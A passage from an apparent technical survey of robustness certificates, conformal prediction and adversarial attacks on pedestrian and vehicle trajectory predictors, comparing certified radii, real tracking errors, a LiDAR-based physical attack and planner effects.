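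The test of the optimal prediction used 500 samples from ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, with 10,000 noisy copies per case. The best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY, in metres, was as follows.

| Noise σ | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | MID | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 m | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 m | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 m | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
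| 1.0 m | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Surprisingly, Trajectron++ becomes more accurate as the noise grows to 1 metre, twice the distance a pedestrian walks between recorded positions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute the gains at low and medium noise to the clustering, which removes stray forecasts. The clustering probably also helps because it chooses 20 representatives from 200,000 forecasts. These cover the possible futures more evenly than 20 random draws, which improves best-of-20 scores. The scores are therefore weak evidence that smoothing would improve the forecast a robot acts on.

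To certify the robustness of all possible predictions, they used one person in the HOTEL scene, 1,000 copies and σ = 0.3 metres. The certified radii are in metres, and a dash means that TrajRS could not certify the model.

| Safety constant s | Trajectron++ | MID | AgentFormer | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | – | – |
| 3 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
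| 5 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The repeated value of 0.73 is the largest radius the method can certify here. When all 1,000 copies are safe at α = 0.001, the formula σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) gives 0.74 metres, or 0.73 if the error is split between the two ends of a confidence interval, as many statistics programs do. With the error split this way and σ = 3 pixels, the formula gives 7.29 pixels, the value MID reached on the Stanford Drone Dataset. For Trajectron++ and MID, the table therefore shows only that no copy failed. Their true radii may be larger, and the test can't show which of the two is more robust.

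A program that always forecasts that people stand still would reach the same ceiling at s = 5 metres for anyone walking at 1.25 metres per second. Its forecasts would miss the ground truth by 3.25 metres on average, and the noise would practically never add the 1.75 metres needed to reach s. At s = 4 metres, the program would still get a radius of about 0.6 metres, more than AgentFormer or MemoNet. The certified radius is informative only if s is small enough that such a program gets no certificate. AgentFormer and MemoNet received no certificate at s = 2 metres, where the program would also get none for that walker.

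### What TrajRS leaves unproved

TrajRS needs the ground truth, so it can't run in a moving car. The boxes of Bahari and colleagues avoid this limitation when the predictor gives a single forecast, because they surround the model's own median.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, also centre their certificate on the smoothed model's own output. They prove that the mean of the noisy outputs changes by at most ε under every perturbation up to

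R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C))

where C is the variance of the noisy outputs. This needs no clamping. For the sideways end point of the constant-velocity rule with σ = 0.2 metres and ε = 1 metre, the formula gives 5.5 centimetres, and the true limit is 5.7. A second version also uses the gradient of the smoothed output and gives a larger radius. Zhang and Frank tested both on a model that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits, a single number, so it remains to be seen how well they work on the 24 coordinates of a forecast.

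The TrajRS theorem also guarantees less than the names of its certificates suggest. If the perturbation is as large as the certified radius, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies are safe, though this share rises for smaller perturbations. For Trajectron++, which reached the ceiling, at least 98 percent of the copies stay safe under any perturbation of 0.12 metres. For AgentFormer at s = 3 metres, the guaranteed share is only 67 percent. The theorem covers the verdict "safe" but not the representative forecast that TrajRS returns. That forecast is likely to be safe if most copies are, but this isn't proved.

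The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so a car would have to run that model to benefit. In the test of all possible predictions, this meant 1,000 copies with 1,000 forecasts each, or a million forecasts for one person at one moment. TrajPAC instead tests the original predictor, so a pass applies to the program the car already uses. Schumann and colleagues, who tested smoothing on vehicles but did not compute certificates, averaged only 20 copies, which is practical to run but far too few for a useful certificate.

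### Converting the radii

The published radii differ in norm, in the number of recorded positions and in how many people the attacker may affect. A box that allows changes of up to r in each of d coordinates fits into an L2 ball of radius r√d, and an L2 ball of radius R contains every change of up to R/√d per coordinate. An L2 ball must therefore have a radius of 0.12 metres to contain TrajPAC's 3-centimetre box for one walker, and 0.27 metres for five people.

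| Certificate | L2 radius | Covered change per coordinate, one person | Covered change per coordinate, five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues, 9 positions | 0.10 m | 2.4 cm | 1.1 cm |
| TrajRS, MemoNet, s = 3 m | 0.17 m | 4.3 cm | 1.9 cm |
| TrajRS, AgentFormer, s = 3 m | 0.25 m | 6.3 cm | 2.8 cm |
| TrajRS, ceiling at σ = 0.3 m | 0.73 m | 18 cm | 8.2 cm |

The TrajRS theorem limits the total change across all people, whereas its definition of robustness limits the change for each person. As a result, the AgentFormer certificate doesn't cover even TrajPAC's 3-centimetre box in a scene with five people. The certificate also uses a safety constant three times as large as TrajPAC's for label robustness.

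The conversion also helps to compare certificates with attacks. S-ATTack made D-Pool forecast collisions by changing each position by an average of 4.2 centimetres. Over nine positions, this implies an average L2 norm of at least 12.6 centimetres, more than the 10 centimetres that Bahari and colleagues certify, so their certificate would not cover a typical successful attack. Tracking errors of 20 centimetres in each of nine positions have an L2 norm of 60 centimetres, six times the certified radius.

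Certifying a box through an L2 ball is overly conservative, because the ball also contains more damaging perturbations. Within a 3-centimetre box, an attacker can move the end of the constant-velocity forecast by up to 1.06 metres. Within the L2 ball that encloses this box, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the last two positions and move the end by up to 2.12 metres. A smoothed predictor could therefore fail certification for the ball although it would be safe in the box. The ball also contains perturbations that no human movement could produce, so the certificate is valid for feasible motion but stricter than it needs to be.

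### Conformal prediction

Robustness certificates limit how far a forecast can move, but planning a safe route depends on how far the forecast is from the path the person actually takes. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for this distance, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes its standard form. The method takes the predictor's errors in K scenes outside its training data and sorts them from smallest to largest. A circle around the forecast then covers the true position with a probability of at least 1 − ε if its radius is the error at place ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ in the sorted list. With 99 scenes and ε = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error.

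The guarantee needs no assumption about the predictor and no limit on the error, but the new scene must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It also holds only on average over scenes, so a 90 percent circle could contain the pedestrian's true position every time someone walks straight on and miss it nearly every time someone steps into the road.

Covering all future steps together requires more data. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the allowed failure probability among the time steps, and notes that this may make the regions too large. With 12 steps and 95 percent coverage overall, each step needs about 99.6 percent coverage, which takes at least 239 recorded scenes. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) argues that real trajectory datasets are often too small to set aside enough scenes for calibration, and recommends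 predictors whose own uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

The robot's behaviour can also invalidate the guarantee. If the robot keeps a wider distance because of the circles, people react differently, and the recorded errors are no longer representative. Binny and Dixit therefore repeat the calibration with data collected under the new behaviour until the circles stop changing. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised the success rate by up to 9.6 percent compared with other conformal methods. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, instead adjusts the circles continuously as new errors come in.

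An attack breaks the guarantee because the attacked input no longer comes from the calibration distribution. The circle keeps its size but moves with the forecast. If a 3-centimetre perturbation shifts the end of a constant-velocity forecast by 1.06 metres, the true position can easily end up outside the circle. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers, 2024) restores coverage by using neural network verification to account for the worst perturbation, and it also works for numerical outputs and the L∞ norm. But these verifiers don't scale to the pedestrian predictors in use. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) attack the calibration data as well. Coverage under attack then changes predictably with the strength of the calibration attack, and a suitable strength can keep coverage near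 the target for a range of later attacks. This takes less computation than verification, but an attacker with a better search method could still lower the coverage.

Smoothing can combine the two guarantees. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input, both for calibration and for prediction. The true position is either inside the circle or outside it, so the argument for smoothed classifiers limits how much an attack can lower the probability that it is inside. With Gaussian noise, calibrating for 96.3 percent coverage would preserve at least 90 percent under every perturbation up to half of σ. The noise has to be random each time, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the coverage. For a pedestrian predictor, one noisy copy would add almost no computation, but the circles would have to be large enough to cover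 the scatter that the noise causes.

*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Neural Network Models* (He, 2024) presents an attack on trajectory predictors for self-driving cars that use conformal prediction. In simulation, the attack causes harmful forecasts while satisfying the assumption behind the coverage guarantee. This is possible in principle because a 90 percent guarantee allows failures in one scene out of ten, and an attacker can try to cause them where they do the most damage.

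## Tests with real perception errors, physical attacks and a planner

The attacks and proofs described so far mostly change the recorded positions directly and evaluate only the forecast. On a robot, a detector and a tracker produce those positions, and a planner uses the forecast to steer or brake. Detectors and trackers make much larger errors than most proofs cover. But these errors aren't chosen to exploit the predictor's weaknesses, and not every wrong forecast changes what the planner does.

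### How far off the recorded positions are

Saadatnejad and colleagues took their perturbation limit of 0.2 metres from two localisation studies published in 2020 and 2021. Newer measurements vary with the sensor. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a wheelchair that locates people with two depth cameras, and its designers checked the positions with a tape measure. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, located the pedestrians in two ETH/UCY videos with a standard person detector and a single calibrated camera. *nuCarla* (2025) gives results on nuScenes for BEVFormer, a camera-only detector for cars. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EgoTraj-Bench*, compared indoor paths from a mobile robot's camera with annotated paths from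 overhead cameras. *aUToTrack* (2019) gives an older figure for a self-driving car.

| Source | Sensor platform | Position error for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework* | wheelchair | mostly below 0.10 m, at most about 0.18 m |
| *aUToTrack* | car | 0.21–0.35 m (root mean square) |
| Taiwo and Ekechi | fixed camera | 0.51 m in HOTEL, 0.59 m in ZARA1 (root mean square) |
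| *nuCarla* | car | 0.64 m (mean) |
| Liu and colleagues | mobile robot | 0.66 m (mean) |

Most of these errors are larger than the radii in the verification studies. TrajPAC's radius of 3 centimetres per coordinate lets a position move by at most 4.2 centimetres. The certified radius of Bahari and colleagues, 10 centimetres for the whole recorded past, allows 3.3 centimetres per position if the error is spread evenly over nine positions. The largest TrajRS certificate on ETH/UCY, 0.73 metres, allows 26 centimetres for each of a lone walker's eight positions if spread the same way. That would cover the wheelchair's errors and the better results of *aUToTrack*, but under this certificate every forecast within 2 metres of the ground truth counts as safe. No published certificate for pedestrians covers errors of half a metre in every position.

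The harm that errors do depends on their pattern as well as their size, because a constant shift of the whole past trajectory is nearly harmless and a zigzag is not. The results of Taiwo and Ekechi allow an estimate of where real errors lie between these extremes. They extrapolated the measured positions in ZARA1 at constant velocity, and the forecast was off by 0.88 metres after 0.4 seconds and 2.63 metres after 2 seconds. Independent errors of 0.59 metres in each position would have caused forecast errors of about 1.3 and 4.6 metres, and a constant error of that size would have caused 0.59 metres at both times. The measured values fit a correlation of about 0.7 between the errors in successive positions. Real tracking errors are therefore milder than the independent noise that TrajPAC samples, if both have the same size, but they are still large enough to ruin a forecast within 2 seconds.

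The errors are also larger in one direction. In ZARA1, the camera misplaced people by 0.22 metres sideways and 0.55 metres along its line of sight, because a single camera measures distance poorly. A perturbation radius that is the same in all directions doesn't describe this.

Laser scanners measure distance directly, but a detector can lose some of that precision. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) examined a roadside detector that found 86 percent of the people but often placed their boxes too inaccurately for the benchmark to count them as correct. The detector's grid has an effective step of 0.31 metres. Correcting only the horizontal centre of each box would have raised the pedestrian score by 44 percentage points, and correcting only the size would have raised it by 11. The same centre error matters less for a car, which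 covers more than twice as many grid cells in each direction.

### Predictors that receive tracker output

Taiwo and Ekechi also tried a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the position expected from the earlier ones. In ZARA1, this reduced the prediction error at 2 seconds from 2.63 to 1.46 metres. The same constant-velocity rule had an error of only 0.39 metres when it started from the annotated positions. They conclude that measurement error matters more than the choice of motion model, and argue that a learned predictor, with only a few hundred short tracks to train on, could not remove noise that the filter already absorbs.

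Results from August 2026 suggest that learned predictors can do better than this. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) fed tracker output from two surveillance video datasets, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, to three recent pedestrian predictors (VISTA, MART and SingularTrajectory). Each predictor also received an estimate of how uncertain every recorded position was, based on the detector's confidence and on how many other detections could have belonged to the same person. The table shows the best-of-20 ADE in metres, with Oxford Town Centre before the slash and VIRAT after it.

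| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean paths | 1.57 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 1.09 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Clean paths, Kalman filter at test time | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.61 |
| Clean paths with simulated tracking noise | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| Simulated noise and a teacher model | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.43 |

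The teacher in the last row is a copy of the predictor that was trained only on clean paths. The predictor being trained receives a noisy version of the same path and learns to match both the teacher's forecast and the ground truth. This training reduced the error by 10 to 46 percent compared with the Kalman filter. However, Da Silva Martins and colleagues don't report how the predictors perform on clean pasts from the same videos, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from the tracker.

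Simulated noise that drifts, so that an error at one step tends to persist at the next, gave VISTA a prediction error of 0.64 metres on Oxford Town Centre, compared with 0.92 metres for independent noise. The difference was smaller for SingularTrajectory (0.60 against 0.70 metres) and negligible for MART. These gains may not hold under attack, since training with random noise barely protected D-Pool from S-ATTack.

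Predictors trained on clean paths are also overconfident when they receive tracker output. On Oxford Town Centre, VISTA's 95 percent prediction regions contained the true future positions only 26 percent of the time. Training with simulated noise and the teacher raised this to 86 percent, but the regions grew from 0.8 to 8 square metres. The same training made MART's regions smaller and more reliable. A planner that relies on regions that are too small can pass too close to people, and error measures such as best-of-20 ADE don't reveal this overconfidence.

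Liu and colleagues used 210 minutes of indoor video to match 36,947 past trajectories seen by a moving robot's camera with the future trajectories recorded by overhead cameras. On average, 37 percent of the past positions were unusable, for example because another person blocked the view. They also used *T2FPV* (2022), which renders the ETH/UCY scenes as a walking person would see them and runs a standard detector and tracker on the result.

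On those rendered scenes, the best-of-20 ADE of MoFlow was 0.67 metres, compared with about 0.20 metres for clean pasts. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the rendered pasts were off by 1.2 to 5.7 metres across scenes. In the real robot data, the pasts were off by 0.66 metres, and MoFlow's best-of-20 ADE was only 0.21 metres. But with a single forecast, MoFlow's error on the same data was 0.84 metres. Liu and colleagues' BiFlow, which learns to reconstruct the clean past while it learns to predict the future, lowered the single-forecast error to 0.70 metres. Filling in only the missing positions helped some older predictors but made MoFlow slightly worse, probably because the remaining positions were wrong too.

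The dataset leaves out some of the worst cases. It includes a past trajectory only if at least three of its positions are usable, and a position is usable only if the person appeared to move at less than 2 metres per second. This removes many tracking errors that make a person seem to jump, but also people who are running.

A perturbation radius can't describe missing positions or identity switches, in which a tracker confuses two people. *RealTraj* (2024) compared earlier work on predictors that tolerate perception errors and found methods for missed detections and for identity switches, but none for localisation errors. By contrast, the attack and verification studies cover small shifts in position but assume that every person is present and correctly labelled.

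Bahari and colleagues tested their smoothed predictor on tracks that a standard detector and tracker had extracted from nuScenes. In the scenes they show, the original predictor's forecast moved far away when it received the tracked past instead of the annotated one. The smoothed predictor's forecasts from both pasts stayed within the certified boxes. The paper reports neither averages over the dataset nor the size of the tracking errors. If the errors exceeded 0.1 metres over the whole past, as the measurements above make likely, the proof didn't cover them. The forecasts may then have stayed in the boxes because the denoiser had removed much of the error.

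### Physical attacks through the sensors

An attacker outside the robot has to deceive its detector or tracker to change a pedestrian's recorded past positions. Several research groups have hijacked trackers by altering camera images so that the box around a roadside object drifts towards the middle of the road. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that these studies looked only at the tracker. A predictor would probably continue the false movement, but the size of the effect has not been measured.

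Lou and colleagues attacked the whole chain from laser scanner to planner. They placed ordinary objects near a parked car, and the laser reflections from the objects shifted the box the detector drew around the car. Trajectron++ then forecast that the parked car would drive into the path of the approaching self-driving car. The attack assumes the attacker knows the detector, the tracker and the predictor.

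The researchers first simulated the attack in 100 nuScenes scenes, with the self-driving car at four speeds. The parked car's forecast path crossed the self-driving car's planned path in up to 63 percent of cases. When they reused the same object positions against another prediction model, AgentFormer, the paths crossed in at most 31 percent. The paper counts these crossings as collisions, but no car hit anything.

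Lou and colleagues then drove a test car past a parked car at 5 and 10 kilometres per hour. In 18 of 20 runs, the attack moved the planned path by more than 1 metre on average, and in several examples the planner called for sudden braking. Objects placed at random did not do this in any of 10 runs. The researchers ran the driving software on sensor data recorded during each run, so the results show what the planner would have commanded.

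The attack was fairly sensitive to where the objects were placed and where the test car drove. It succeeded in 3 of 5 runs when the objects were 10 centimetres from their intended places, and in only 1 of 5 when they were 30 centimetres away. It succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the test car drove 1 metre further to the left or right. Yu and colleagues add that an attack aimed at a single moment is short-lived and easy to filter out, so their successor attack, which also targets a parked car, spans several forecasts.

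Neither attack involved a pedestrian, and nobody appears to have tested a physical attack on the forecast for a person on foot. The results for parked cars may not transfer. The objects stay beside a parked car during the whole approach, but a walking person would leave them behind within a step or two, so the method would at best work on someone standing still. However, a person reflects fewer laser points than a car, so a few false points might shift the bounding box more easily, and a predictor could turn that small shift into a large error, as the constant-velocity rule does.

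### What a planner does with a wrong forecast

A successful attack on the forecast often leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. Lou and colleagues compared 400 plans made under attack with plans for the same situations without an attack. They counted a change of more than 2 metres along the road as sudden braking or acceleration, and more than 1 metre sideways as a lane change. Slightly more than half of the plans fell into one of these groups. The others hardly changed, but the comparison doesn't show whether the planner was robust to the wrong forecast or the attack had not produced a threatening one.

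A bad plan also matters less if the car soon makes a new one. In AdvDO's simulated driving tests, replanning every half second more than halved the number of collisions, even though the attack continued. Lou and colleagues measured one plan at a time, so their figures are of little use for estimating how often a car that keeps replanning would end up in danger.

For pedestrians, the evidence on planners comes from simulation. Bahari and colleagues used a simulator in which a robot has to cross a crowd to reach its destination. They trained a network to imitate an existing navigation program, using 5,000 of the program's runs, and then added random noise to the network's input.

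| Robot's input | Collision rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 13.1% | 0.272 |
| Noise of size 0.2 | 21.0% | 0.230 |
| Noise of size 0.2, with denoiser | 15.1% | 0.263 |

The noise raised the collision rate by 7.9 percentage points, and the denoiser removed three quarters of the increase. This supports cleaning the input but doesn't test the certificate, because the robot used neither the median forecast nor the certified boxes. Even without noise, the robot hit someone in about one run in eight. Its network estimates how people interact and chooses the next action directly, so it only loosely resembles a robot that plans around a 4.8-second forecast.

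Tests like this measure the effects of errors the researchers chose, here random ones, and can't establish the worst case. Deliberate errors can have much larger effects, as when S-ATTack made D-Pool forecast far more collisions than much larger random noise did. We can therefore infer little from the 21.0 percent collision rate about what an attacker could do to the robot. Nobody connected the predictor attacked by S-ATTack to a planner, though, so we don't know how many of the forecast collisions would have made a robot brake or swerve.

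Taiwo and Ekechi traced how errors in a whole perception system affect a robot's decision to stop or proceed. They placed simulated stationary robots on a 1-metre grid over the HOTEL and ZARA1 recordings. A robot should stop whenever a person comes within 0.5 metres. The decision depends on the person's current position, so the test involves no forecasting, but the predictor in a full system would receive the same tracks.

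They compared three stopping rules. The first uses the estimated distance as it is. The second adds a safety margin of two standard deviations of the estimated position error. The third ignores the distance along the camera's line of sight and stops for anyone whose sideways distance is small. With accurate positions, the third rule can't miss a danger because the sideways distance never exceeds the full distance, but most of its stops are unnecessary.

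| Stopping rule | Dangers missed, ZARA1 / HOTEL | Time stopped without need, ZARA1 / HOTEL |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance | 40.6% / 71.4% | 1.1% / 1.1% |
| Estimated distance with margin | 15.1% / 46.7% | 11.7% / 14.0% |
| Sideways distance only | 13.0% / 51.2% | 20.6% / 14.6% |

Of the two cautious rules, the margin offers the better trade-off, but only if the position estimates are good. When distance was inferred more crudely, from a person's apparent height, the same margin caused unnecessary stops 2.4 to 3.3 times as often as the sideways rule. This suggests that certified boxes could also be too cautious in practice. The margin was roughly 0.6 metres wide, based on an error estimate of about 0.3 metres before filtering, while the last certified box for EqMotion extends 0.99 metres from its centre to a corner. A robot that kept clear of every such box would probably stop often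 in a crowd.

Most dangers were missed because the system had no position for the person. In ZARA1, robots using the estimated distance overlooked 56.7 percent of the cases in which a particular person was too close. Missing positions accounted for 33.0 percentage points of this and wrong positions for 23.7. In HOTEL, missing positions accounted for 64.2 of 77.5 points. The predictor can't forecast a path for someone it has no record of, so making it more robust would not have helped in these cases. The standard detector had not been trained on views from above, and it found only 43 percent of the people in ZARA1 and 26 percent in HOTEL. A better-suited detector would miss fewer people, though the mobile robot of Liu and colleagues, with its camera at street level, also lost more than a third of the positions.
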